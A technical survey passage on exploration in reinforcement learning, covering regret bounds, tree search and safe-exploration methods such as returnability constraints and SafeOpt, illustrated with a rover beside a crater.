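R-max drops its optimism about a pair all at once, when a count reaches a threshold. UCRL2, which Auer, Jaksch and Ortner (2009) presented in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, reduces it gradually. It works in episodes:

1. From all its experience so far, the agent estimates the reward and the transition probabilities of every state-action pair, each with a margin of error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.
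2. It considers the set of all MDPs that fit within these margins. With high probability, the true MDP is one of them.
3. It finds the MDP in this set that allows the highest average reward, together with a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
4. It follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, and then starts a new episode.

For a move the rover has never tried, the margins are wide enough to include every outcome. The set of plausible models then includes one in which the cell south of the base is the best place on the map, and UCRL2 picks this kind of model.

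For a task with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most

$$c_1 \, D S \sqrt{A T \log (T/\delta)}$$

where $c_1$ is a constant. Apart from the logarithm, four times as many steps only double the bound, so the average loss per step halves. The same report proves that some tasks cost any algorithm a regret of at least a constant times $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

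The new quantity in the bound is $D$, the diameter of the MDP. For each pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average, and the diameter is the largest of these averages. The bound depends on $D$ because a poor trial can take the agent to a bad part of the task, where it may lose reward for about $D$ steps before it gets back. If the crew needs 200 steps to return the rover to its base, and the samples are ten steps further on, the diameter is at least 210.

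Without a crew, no policy leads out of the crater, so the diameter and the regret bound are both infinite. Auer and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds" on regret. They call it a much weaker assumption than the one behind some earlier results, in which every policy eventually visits every state. But it still rules out every trap, because it requires a way back from every state.

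### Smaller bonuses and fewer places to look

Later algorithms waste fewer trials, partly by using the spread of the results. A machine that pays 0.4 every time needs fewer trials than one that pays 0 or 1 at random. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer had already found that a version of UCB1 that measured each machine's variance did substantially better in nearly all their tests, though they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for a method of this kind in tasks with many states.

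Their algorithm, UCBVI, adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The main part of the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8 L \, \mathrm{Var}(V')}{n}}$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor and $\mathrm{Var}(V')$ is the variance of the estimated value of the next state. If an action leads to several states that are all about equally good, this part nearly vanishes, and the agent doesn't need to learn exactly how often each state follows. Two further terms correct for errors in the estimates themselves.

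In episodes of $H$ steps, UCBVI lowers the regret bound from the order of $HS\sqrt{AT}$, for UCRL2, to $\sqrt{HSAT}$. With 100 states and 16-step episodes, the new bound is 40 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms, but with four actions it applies only after about 16 billion steps. The bonus also has no effect until the agent has tried an action. UCBVI values an untried action at $H$, the highest total reward possible in an episode, so it favors the first step into the crater as much as before. The setting also assumes that the agent can always recover, since every episode ends after $H$ steps and the next one starts afresh.

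Optimism can also make an agent keep trying to reach states that are unreachable. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that designers often include such states in the state space. A common version of the Taxi task has 500 states, of which 100 are unreachable. UCRL2 assumes these states give the highest reward and keeps trying new ways to reach them, because it can never rule out a tiny chance of success. Its regret then grows in proportion to time.

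Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, cuts these attempts short. If the agent has tried an action in a state more than about $\sqrt{t/SA}$ times without reaching a new state, TUCRL assigns zero probability to that action leading to an unseen state. In the Taxi task, with six actions, the threshold is 10 tries after 300,000 steps and 100 after 30 million. Because the threshold rises, the agent occasionally has another burst of exploration. Averaged over 20 runs, TUCRL learned the task while UCRL2's regret kept growing linearly. With the 100 states removed, the two performed about equally well.

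Some of this waste is unavoidable, because an agent can't distinguish an unreachable state from one that is very hard to reach. Fruit and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns efficiently whenever the state is reachable, its regret can't eventually slow to logarithmic growth when the state is unreachable.

TUCRL doesn't require the task as a whole to have a finite diameter, so it allows for states that the agent can't reach. It still can't cope with traps, because Fruit and colleagues assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach.

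Lim and Auer (2012), in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, limited exploration by distance instead. Their agent receives no rewards and has to learn to find its way around, and they judge it by how much exploration it needs. It only has to learn to reach states that are within $L$ steps of its start on average. The limit applies to the average because the agent may sometimes reach a state quickly by luck but take too long on most attempts.

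Even this restriction could force the agent to search everywhere, since the quickest way to a nearby state might pass through distant ones. Lim and Auer therefore build the set incrementally. A new state qualifies only if the agent can reach it within $L$ steps by a policy that acts inside the states that already qualify. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) specifies that such a policy takes a reset action whenever it leaves the set. This action returns the agent to the start with certainty from any state. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (2020) contrasts this reset with the usual assumption of a bounded diameter, which guarantees a route between any two states.

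Later work has mostly aimed for better routes within the same area. According to *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (2023), the original goal allows the agent to take nearly $L$ steps to a state it could reach in far fewer.

On the rover's map, with $L = 5$, the rover would not learn routes to anything more than five steps from its base, which could save a lot of driving. But the crater is only one step away, so with a reset action available, it counts as a nearby state like any other, and the rover would have to learn a reliable way of getting into it.

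### Imagined samples

All the algorithms with near-optimality guarantees explore for a long time. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, argues that the cause is the guarantee itself. Under the usual standard, called PAC-MDP (for "probably approximately correct"), an agent must with high probability satisfy

$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) \ge V^*(s_t) - \epsilon$$

on all but a polynomial number of steps. Here $V^*$ is the optimal value and $V^{\mathcal{A}_t}$ is the value of what the agent does from its current state $s_t$ onwards. An agent that has to come this close to the best policy must keep checking actions that are very probably worse, perhaps for longer than it will be in use.

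Kawaguchi sets a lower target. Imagine that the agent could try each action in each state $h$ more times, and consider every model of the task that it might then hold. The new target is the value the agent would expect under whichever of these models is closest to the truth. The agent pursues it optimistically, by assuming that all $h$ imagined samples turn out as well as they can. With $u(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')$ for the worth of landing in $s'$, its estimate is

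$$\tilde{V}(s) = \max_a \left[ \sum_{s'} \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)+h}\, u(s,a,s') + \frac{h}{n(s,a)+h} \max_{s'} u(s,a,s') \right]$$

The real samples share a weight of $n/(n+h)$, and the best successor gets an extra $h/(n+h)$. The paper's closed form leaves out this extra term, which must be a slip. Without it, the weights don't add up to 1, and where rewards are positive, rarely tried actions would look worse than they are instead of better. Kawaguchi's general definition, a maximum over all the models that $h$ samples could produce, requires the term.

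A small $h$ ends exploration early because the extra weight shrinks quickly. With $h = 1$, the weight is 10% after nine trials and about 1% after 100. The statistical error in the agent's estimates shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is still around 10% after 100 trials. The agent therefore stops deliberate exploration well before its estimates are accurate, although it keeps refining them from the actions it takes.

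An algorithm whose exploration bonus shrinks too fast may settle permanently on the wrong action. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proved that no algorithm can meet the PAC-MDP standard if its bonus shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their counterexample has two slot machines, one with a fixed payment and one with random payments that are slightly better on average. After an unlucky start on the random machine, the agent moves to the fixed one, and its bonus is by then too small to bring it back. In some tasks, the agent has a more than 15% chance of falling below the standard on an unlimited number of steps.

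Kawaguchi's method can recover the full guarantee if $h$, the number of imagined samples per action, is large enough. For a chain of five states with two actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards up to 1, the formula in the proof gives an $h$ of about 7,000 for an error of one point at 90% confidence. The experiments used $h$ values of 1, 8 and 16.

In that chain, the best policy is to move to the far end, but the rewards encourage staying at the start. Kawaguchi also tested a version where attempts to leave the start succeed only 5% of the time. The comparison includes MBIE, which chooses an optimistic model within confidence bounds, much as UCRL2 does. The table gives the average reward per step after 3,000 steps, over 1,000 runs.

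| Algorithm | Original chain | Chain with a hard first step |
|---|---|---|
| Kawaguchi, $h = 1$ | 0.357 | 0.339 |
| Kawaguchi, $h = 8$ | 0.343 | 0.715 |
| Kawaguchi, $h = 16$ | 0.328 | 0.678 |
| MBIE, set to an error of 0.01 | 0.160 | 0.270 |
| MBIE, set to an error of 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.697 |

No policy in this task can be worth more than 20 points, so MBIE with a permitted error of 10,000 guarantees nothing. It still did much better than the version with a meaningful guarantee, which supports Kawaguchi's complaint. The hard first step makes a very small $h$ risky. With $h = 1$, the agent often got stuck at the start, and results varied widely. The bottom tenth of runs earned 0.196 or less, and the top tenth earned 0.772 or more. The right $h$ therefore depends on how rare the important events are, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

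Reducing $h$ doesn't protect the rover from its first fall either. For an untried move, $n = 0$, so the weight on the best successor is $h/h = 1$ however small $h$ is. A smaller $h$ only makes repeat falls less likely. With $h = 1$, one fall from a cell halves the weight, while with $h = 8$ it takes eight falls to halve it.

### What the bounds limit

These methods limit harm when accidents are reversible and show up in the reward. If every play of machine B hurt somebody and its low average reflected that, UCB1 would keep the expected number of injuries in 10,000 plays below about 823, and injuries would become rarer over time. Such a limit is probably enough for a website testing advertisements, where losses are small and visitors are plentiful. If the reward doesn't reflect the harm, as with a 500-point sample at the bottom of the crater, the same methods lead the agent to the unsafe state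 as often as possible.

Another weakness of the PAC-MDP standard is that it barely penalizes an agent for getting trapped, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state. In a crater with no way out, all actions are equally useless, so all of them are optimal. A rover that fell in on its first move could sit there for years without taking another sub-optimal step, and it would still meet the standard. Kolter and Ng note that the standard avoids assumptions about getting from one state to another because it doesn't specify when the sub-optimal steps occur.

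Regret measured from the starting state, as for UCRL2, does include the loss, because the stranded rover falls another 10 points behind on every trip it would have made. But Kawaguchi observes that regret bounds in the literature all rely on some assumption that the agent can get back, because one early mistake could otherwise prevent it from ever following the best policy. Kawaguchi instead averages the loss over the states the agent visits, which needs no such assumption because it gives early irreversible mistakes less weight.

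Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state in which one action is right and any other leads to a state with a very low value. An agent without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action, and it can't learn that the action is good without trying the others. They therefore score each policy by its value from the worst starting state, and they consider their results interesting mainly for tasks in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

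This is a reasonable way to define learning, but it does nothing to keep the rover away from the edge. The rover's data on an untried move are consistent with both a rich sample and a long drop, and an optimistic algorithm tries the move because it might lead to the sample. An agent that chose actions by their lower confidence bounds would stay away from the edge, and later methods use confidence bounds in this cautious way.

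## Search trees that concentrate trials, from 2006

Confidence bounds are more powerful when an agent applies them to whole sequences of actions. A rover that plans ten moves ahead, with four directions at each step, has about a million sequences to consider. A search tree organises these sequences, with the current state as its root, actions as its branches, and the states they lead to as its nodes. Sequences that begin the same way share their first branches, so a few poor results near the root can count against every sequence that continues from there. If a search could leave out half the actions at every step, the rover would have only 1,024 sequences to consider.

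### One round of UCT

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed a search of this kind called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. It needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. UCT treats every node as a separate slot-machine problem and applies UCB1's index there. The usual version repeats four steps:

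1. **Selection.** From the root, the search follows the action with the highest index at each node, $\bar{x} + \sqrt{2 \ln N / n}$. Here $N$ counts the earlier rounds that passed through the node, $n$ counts those that took the action, and $\bar{x}$ is their average total reward.
2. **Expansion.** When the search comes to an action it hasn't tried, it takes that action and adds the resulting state to the tree.
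3. **Simulation.** From the new node it plays on to the end, often with random moves, or else estimates the node's value directly.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the counts and averages of every action on the path back to the root.

When time runs out, the agent takes the root action with the highest average. It can then search again from the state it reaches.

Suppose the rover is at its base beside the crater. To keep the tree small, the search considers only north and east as first moves, and only north, east and south after a first move east. It scores each simulated trip from 0 for a fall to 1 for the straight route. After eight rounds, the root looks like this:

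| First move | Rounds | Average score | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.51 |
| East | 3 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.58 |

The three trips that began with a move east scored 0.7, 0.5 and 0. The first added the node, the second went north from there, and the third went south into the crater. In the ninth round the search picks east, because east has the higher index. At the next node it has not yet tried east, so it adds that move and continues the trip. This trip happens to follow the straight route and scores 1.

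The update raises the average for a first move east to 0.55 over four rounds. Its index is now 1.60, compared with 1.54 for north, so the tenth round also starts east. At the second level, all three moves have had one round each, so their bonuses are equal and the search picks east again because it scored best. The tree is already growing towards the straight route, and the search will not try the move south again until its bonus has grown enough to make up for its lower score.

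Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees, where the number of rounds it needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of possible games. Alpha-beta, the classical method for searching game trees, did about equally well. In a second task, a sailing boat had to cross grids of up to 40×40 squares in shifting wind, and UCT needed far fewer simulator calls than two earlier planners to reach the same accuracy. UCT had some help, because its value estimates for new nodes were the true values with random errors of up to 10%.

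Kocsis and Szepesvári also argued that the chance of recommending a wrong action falls to zero as the rounds accumulate. UCB1's guarantee doesn't directly apply, because the rewards at a node drift as the search below it changes its choices. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) found that Kocsis and Szepesvári's argument relies on an independence assumption that doesn't hold. They proved convergence for a larger bonus, proportional to $N^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. With $N = 10{,}000$ rounds through a node and $n = 100$ through one of its actions, the larger bonus is about 1.0 before constants, compared with 0.43 for the original. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the 2019 proof covers tasks in which an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, and later work extended it to random outcomes.

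### A good leaf behind poor branches

Convergence can be extremely slow. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a chain of $D$ steps, at each of which the agent can stop or go on. With $D = 20$, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Going on all 20 times gives a reward of 1.

Until the search first reaches the end, going on has always paid at least $1/D$ less than stopping at once. The search goes on only when the bonus covers this gap. If $n_d$ is the number of rounds in which it has gone on at least $d$ times, that requires

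$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n_{d-1}}{n_d}} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \quad \text{or} \quad n_{d-1} \ge e^{\,n_d/(2D^2)}$$

The search must also have stopped at each step at least as often as it went on, so the counts at least double with each step back towards the root. By the time UCT first finds the reward of 1 in the 20-step chain, it has gone on six times in at least 8,192 rounds. The inequality then requires at least 28,000 rounds in which it went on five times, and about 1.6 quadrillion in which it went on four times. The number of rounds in which it went on three times is $e$ to the power of two trillion, with three steps left before the root. Trying every path in a full two-action tree of the same depth would take about a million rounds.

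A branch's average includes the poor choices the search has tried there, while its value depends on the best leaf, so the average plus the bonus can stay below the branch's true value for a very long time. Coquelin and Munos therefore call UCT too optimistic, since it settles early on a branch that looks good.

In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024), Orseau and Munos corrected an error in the original proofs and extended them to the search used in the game-playing program AlphaGo and its successors. For that search, the number of rounds grows roughly as $2^{2^D}$ if the program's neural network gives both actions equal weight. The proofs also assume that the search keeps revisiting finished paths, so a search that remembers which paths it has exhausted can avoid the problem when outcomes are certain. The chain is a contrived worst case, and a good network would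 help, but even a short chain can mislead UCT. In experiments by Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, reported in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024), UCT recommended stopping at the first step of a ten-step chain.

### Cutting branches sooner

One safe alternative is to keep a separate confidence bound for every leaf and give each node the highest bound among the leaves below it. These are true upper bounds, but the search then has to sample every leaf, and their number doubles with each level. Coquelin and Munos reduce the work by assuming that the tree is smooth. At depth $d$, no leaf below a node may be worse than the best leaf below it by more than a known amount $\delta_d$. Their algorithm, BAST, gives each node $i$ the bound

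$$B_i = \min\left\{ \max_{j} B_j, \;\; \bar{x}_i + \delta_d + c_{n_i} \right\}$$

where $j$ runs over the node's children and $c_{n_i}$ is a margin of error that shrinks with the number of visits.

Suppose the tree has 20 levels and a branch at depth 4 has averaged 0.3, with a margin of 0.1 and $\delta_4 = 0.44$. Unless the margin was too small, none of the branch's 65,536 leaves can be worth more than $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.44 = 0.84$. If the best leaf elsewhere is worth 0.95, the search stops choosing the branch without having explored most of it. Coquelin and Munos call this a cut but add that the algorithm never deletes a branch. The search could return to it if the margin grew.

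"Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search" tests BAST on finding the peak of a wavy curve from noisy yes-or-no results, with up to $2^{20}$ points as leaves. After a million rounds, BAST had lost less per round than a search with a separate bound for every leaf, even with the smoothness constant set to 20, when 7 would have been enough. Setting the constant too low is more dangerous, because at zero BAST is almost the same as UCT and can be misled in the same way. The chain that misleads UCT isn't smooth, since leaves worth 0 and 1 sit side by side at its end. A valid smoothness bound $\delta_d$ for that chain is therefore 1 at every depth, which is too large to rule out any branches.

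### Trees over a continuous range

A tree can also divide up a single choice, such as how fast to drive. Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010), in *X-Armed Bandits*, developed this idea into hierarchical optimistic optimisation, or HOO. The root stands for the whole range of actions, its two children for the two halves, their children for the quarters, and so on. In each round, HOO follows the child with the higher bound until it reaches an untried region, tries one action from that region, and adds it to the tree. For a region at depth $h$ that has received $T$ of the $n$ trials so far, HOO first calculates

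$$U = \hat{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{T}} + \nu_1 \rho^h$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the average reward from the region. The square root allows for bad luck, as in UCB1, and the last term allows for better actions elsewhere in the region. The constants $\nu_1 > 0$ and $\rho < 1$ describe how quickly rewards can vary, so this term shrinks as the regions get smaller. The region's final bound is the smaller of $U$ and the higher of its children's bounds, and an untried region has an infinite bound.

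For example, let $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\rho = 1/2$. Suppose that 200 of the first 1,000 trials fell in a region covering an eighth of the range, and that they averaged 0.3. The region's $U$ is $0.3 + 0.26 + 0.125$, or about 0.69. If the best speed earns 0.9, HOO will soon put nearly all its trials elsewhere and divide the range finely only around the good speeds.

The bound is valid if rewards don't drop suddenly beside the best action. Written with a measure of difference $\ell(x,y)$ between two actions, the assumption is

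$$f(x) - f(y) \le \max\{f^* - f(x), \; \ell(x,y)\}$$

where $f$ is the average reward of an action and $f^*$ is the highest. At the best action the first term in the braces is zero, so the reward can fall no faster than $\ell$ allows. Around worse actions the condition is looser. The regions must also shrink at a steady rate, as measured by $\ell$.

Under these assumptions, HOO's expected regret after $n$ trials is at most of the order of

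$$n^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$$

apart from logarithms and an arbitrarily small increase in $d$. The number $d$ measures how quickly the count of small regions needed to fill the set of nearly best actions grows as the regions shrink. If $\ell$ matches the shape of the peak, $d$ is zero and regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. This holds however many quantities the agent has to set at once, although the constant in front may be much larger with more of them.

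The regret bound grows much faster if the designer's assumption about smoothness is a poor match for the reward function. If there are ten quantities and the peak is rounded like a parabola, but the designer allows for a sharp, cone-shaped one, then $d$ is 5 and the exponent rises from 1/2 to 6/7. For a million trials, that raises the bound from 1,000 to about 139,000, before constants. Bubeck and colleagues admit that choosing the constants well is difficult because the designer doesn't know the reward function, and *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) notes that HCT, a later algorithm of the same kind, also requires the smoothness to be specified in advance.

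### Simulated falls and real ones

In the two-level example, one of the nine trips ended in the crater. In a simulator, that fall takes a fraction of a second and gives the search useful information, but on a real site it could mean losing the rover. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so whether a search tree prevents harm depends mainly on where its trials take place.

If the rover built its tree from real trips, UCT would make its falls rarer but would not end them, because UCB1 never rules out an action entirely.

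The risk is more obvious in the applications that Bubeck and colleagues mention, such as pricing a product, setting a transmitter's power and choosing the temperature of a chemical reaction, which may all involve real trials. Because untried regions have infinite bounds, HOO's first two trials test one action in each half of the range. If the upper half includes temperatures that would burst the vessel, one of those trials could burst it. The smoothness assumption gives no protection either, because it may not hold. It excludes a sudden drop beside the best action, but a reaction may yield more as it gets hotter until it suddenly runs out of control.

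How much an agent should explore also depends on where its trials take place. Painter and colleagues point out that regret added up over every trial is the right measure when trials have real consequences. In a simulator, only the action finally recommended matters, so they measure only that action's expected loss, called simple regret. This measure allows many more bad trials, which would be reckless outside a simulator. Their Boltzmann Tree Search picks actions at random, with better-looking ones more likely, and values each state by its best action instead of by the average of everything tried. They prove that its simple regret shrinks exponentially with the number of trials.

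### When the model is wrong

The quality of a simulated search is limited by the accuracy of its simulator. Chess programs can use the rules of the game as a perfect simulator, but most real tasks have no equivalent. A program can instead learn a model from experience. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), searches in such a model and plays chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level.

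Learned models are least reliable for unfamiliar behaviour, where exploration needs them most. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate for policies that differ from those that gathered its data, which limits how much planning can improve on the program's existing policy. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that errors also grow as the search looks further ahead in two board games and three video games, though MuZero still played well because its planning corrected for some of them. Such errors are more dangerous near a crater than in a board game.

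More rounds of search don't correct errors in a learned model. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) explains that the values in the tree converge to those of the best policy in the learned model, and that this policy can be arbitrarily bad in the real environment where the model is inaccurate. In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) trained a cost predictor for tree search in a simulator that overrated a sensor. The agent behaved more safely when the sensor error was at most 11.7% than when it reached 32.5%.

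Finding where a model is wrong may be easier than correcting it. In experiments in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (2023), a network that estimated the model's errors improved the search, and learning those estimates was much easier than learning the correct transitions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests learning about dangers in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in the real world, where it says some exploration will probably always be necessary.

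A model's errors last longest on the branches that the search has cut, because the agent doesn't collect the data that would correct them. If the rover's map leaves out a pit on the straight route, the search concentrates on that route and the rover discovers the mistake by falling in. But if the map shows a pit on the detour that isn't there, simulated trips along the detour end badly, so the rover never drives that way, even if it is the only safe route. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* would make the rover more likely to try the detour, because it adds a bonus for actions whose results the model predicts with high uncertainty. However, the same bonus would also draw the rover towards real pits that its map shows only vaguely.

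## Staying inside states known to be safe, from 2012

Methods based on confidence bounds and search trees treat a fall into the crater as lost reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. From about 2012, a series of papers aimed instead for an agent that never enters an unsafe state, even while it is still learning which states are unsafe, and that does as well as it can within that limit. Such an agent may miss the best policy, because that policy may lead through states that the agent can't show to be safe in advance.

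Later proofs confirmed that the agent needs a safe place to start and some reason to believe that what it learns there also holds a little further on. Unlike a task hierarchy, the newer methods don't require the designers to know where the crater is, because the rover can find it without falling in if there are detectable signs of it in the ground before the edge.

### Policies that can return

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected to the usual assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, because few physical systems satisfy it. For example, a skier who takes the wrong slope may end up in a valley with no lift back up. Beginners flying model helicopters allow for this by staying low enough to switch off the motor and still land safely.

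Moldovan and Abbeel turn this caution into a condition on policies, which amounts to returnability. The agent leaves its home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until a recall comes at a random time $T$. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\left[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\right] \ge \delta$$

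where $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it never does. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities $P$. It has only a belief $\beta$, which is a probability distribution over what they might be. The left-hand side is therefore the agent's overall chance of getting home, averaged over everything it considers possible. At $\delta = 0.98$, that chance must be at least 98%.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that listing the safe states and forbidding all others can fail when outcomes are random, because the danger may depend on how often the agent visits a state. For example, crossing a weak bridge once may be an acceptable risk, but crossing it all day is not. A list of states can only permit or forbid the bridge, not limit how often the agent crosses it.

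The condition also requires a single return policy that works well enough across the whole belief. Suppose the rover has two equally likely maps, and the only way back is to the left on one and to the right on the other, with a trap on the wrong side. Each map has a return policy, but the rover doesn't know which one to use.

A third shortcut, planning with the average of all the possible models, can make a dangerous action look safe. Imagine a slope that the rover can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%. But the rover's real chance of getting back up is 50%, however often it tries.

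Checking the exact condition is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning logic puzzles into maps on which the agent can get home only if the puzzle has a solution. They then replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step. If the agent believes that a move works with probability $p$, the penalty is

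$$2p(1-p)$$

A move that is sure to work carries no penalty, while the uncertain slope carries 0.5 per attempt. If $v$ is the value of standing at the bottom of a slope and trying until the rover gets home, then

$$v = -2p(1-p) + p + (1-p)v, \quad \text{so} \quad v = 2p - 1$$

The true chance is $p$, so this method overestimates the risk of failure by a factor of two. It counts the rover's 50% chance of return as zero, and an 80% chance as 60%. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in one of their examples. The error makes the method more cautious, so it rules out some exploration that the exact condition would permit.

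The agent first finds the best return policy, then looks for the exploration policy that has the highest bonus for unfamiliar states and meets the stricter condition. The bonus can come from R-max or most other optimistic algorithms.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, which made many descents irreversible. It had 15,000 steps to learn the terrain. The table shows how much it learned, measured by the fall in the entropy, or total uncertainty, of its height map.

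| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that checked its return route on the averaged model did just as badly, even with the requirement set at 98%. Safety therefore helped exploration up to a point, but among the three restricted rovers, the one that accepted the most risk learned nearly five times as much as the most cautious one.

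Returnability guards against traps but not other kinds of harm. For example, a rover that damages a scientific instrument but still gets home meets the condition. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework can also limit the probability of leaving a set of states designated as safe, but someone has to supply that set.

### Certifying a choice before trying it

Bounded exploration restricts an agent to states known to be safe. The agent may explore freely in a safe part of the state space if it can recover from even the worst action there, or if the harm would be limited. For example, a quadcopter can experiment high above the ground because a pilot has time to rescue it. If the agent has a model of its environment, it can also check whether an action would take it outside the safe region before acting.

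The set of states that designers mark as safe may be much too small, so later methods let the agent expand it as it learns. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) showed how to do this in a task without states. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, repeatedly chooses a setting $x$, such as the positions of electrodes on a patient's spine, and receives a noisy measurement of its value $f(x)$. A setting is safe if $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. The algorithm searches for the best setting but must not try an unsafe one.

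SafeOpt starts from a seed set, which contains at least one setting that the designers know to be safe. It also assumes that similar settings have similar values. One form of this assumption is a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how steeply the value can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \, d(x,x')$$

where $d$ is the distance between two settings. The other form is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. After some measurements, it gives every setting a predicted value $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt turns these into a confidence interval

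$$\mu(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\, \sigma(x)$$

and keeps only the part consistent with all earlier intervals. The ends of what remains are the lower bound $l_t(x)$ and the upper bound $u_t(x)$, where $t$ counts the measurements. The number $\beta_t$ controls how cautious the algorithm is.

The lower bound at one setting can now certify another. If $x$ is already in the safe set, the algorithm adds $x'$ whenever

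$$l_t(x) - L\, d(x,x') \ge h$$

Even if the value at $x$ is as low as the data allow and falls toward $x'$ as steeply as the assumption allows, it is still above the threshold at $x'$.

### The rover's certificate

For the rover beside the crater, suppose safety is positive on firm ground and negative in the crater, and the threshold is 0. The rover stands one cell north of its base, where its measurements give a lower bound of 1.5 on safety. The designers assume that safety changes by at most 1 per cell of distance. Every cell within a distance of 1.5 must then have a safety of at least 0, which certifies all eight surrounding cells, including the diagonal ones at a distance of about 1.41. The nearest crater cell is 2 away, so its lower bound is only $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, and the rover stays out.

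The rover can now drive to its base, right beside the crater, and measure again. If the lower bound there is 0.8, that is too low to certify anything a full cell away, so the crater stays off limits. An R-max rover would still try the step south, but this one does not because the step might be unsafe.

The safety guarantee depends on the assumed slope. If safety can actually change by 2 per cell, a point 1.5 away could have a safety of $1.5 - 2 \times 1.5 = -1.5$. Even the next cell could be at −0.5, and the rover would drive into it after wrongly certifying it as safe. More measurements at the rover's current position would not reveal the mistake, because those measurements are correct and only the extrapolation is wrong.

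Assuming a steeper slope is safer, but it can keep the rover from moving at all. With an assumed slope of 2, a lower bound of 1.5 at a cell guarantees safety only within 0.75 of that cell, and no neighboring cell is that close.

The rover also needs to measure something that worsens gradually before an accident. The tilt of the ground may work for a crater with a sloping rim. It would give no warning of a sheer-walled pit in level ground, because the cell beside the pit is flat. A sensor that only detects falls after they happen would give no warning either.

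### Expanding the safe set

SafeOpt looks for settings that could extend the safe set, because a set that never grew would be of little use. A safe setting is an expander if a result equal to its upper confidence bound would certify at least one new setting as safe. SafeOpt also tracks the safe settings that might still be the best. In each round, it tries the setting from these two groups that has the widest confidence interval.

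Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and comes within a chosen error of the best setting it could safely reach. Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, the opposite of its meaning in Moldovan and Abbeel's condition. SafeOpt may still miss the best setting overall, because no algorithm that relies on this kind of certificate can reach a setting that lies beyond a band of unsafe ones. On the rover's map, such an algorithm would never discover a rich, safe site on the far side of a long crater.

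Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt, which searches for expanders, with a simpler method that picked the certified setting with the highest upper bound. Over 100 random functions with up to 100 starting points each, the simpler method ended further on average from the best reachable setting than SafeOpt did. It sometimes got stuck because it neglected poor settings at the edge of the safe set, where new measurements would have certified better ones.

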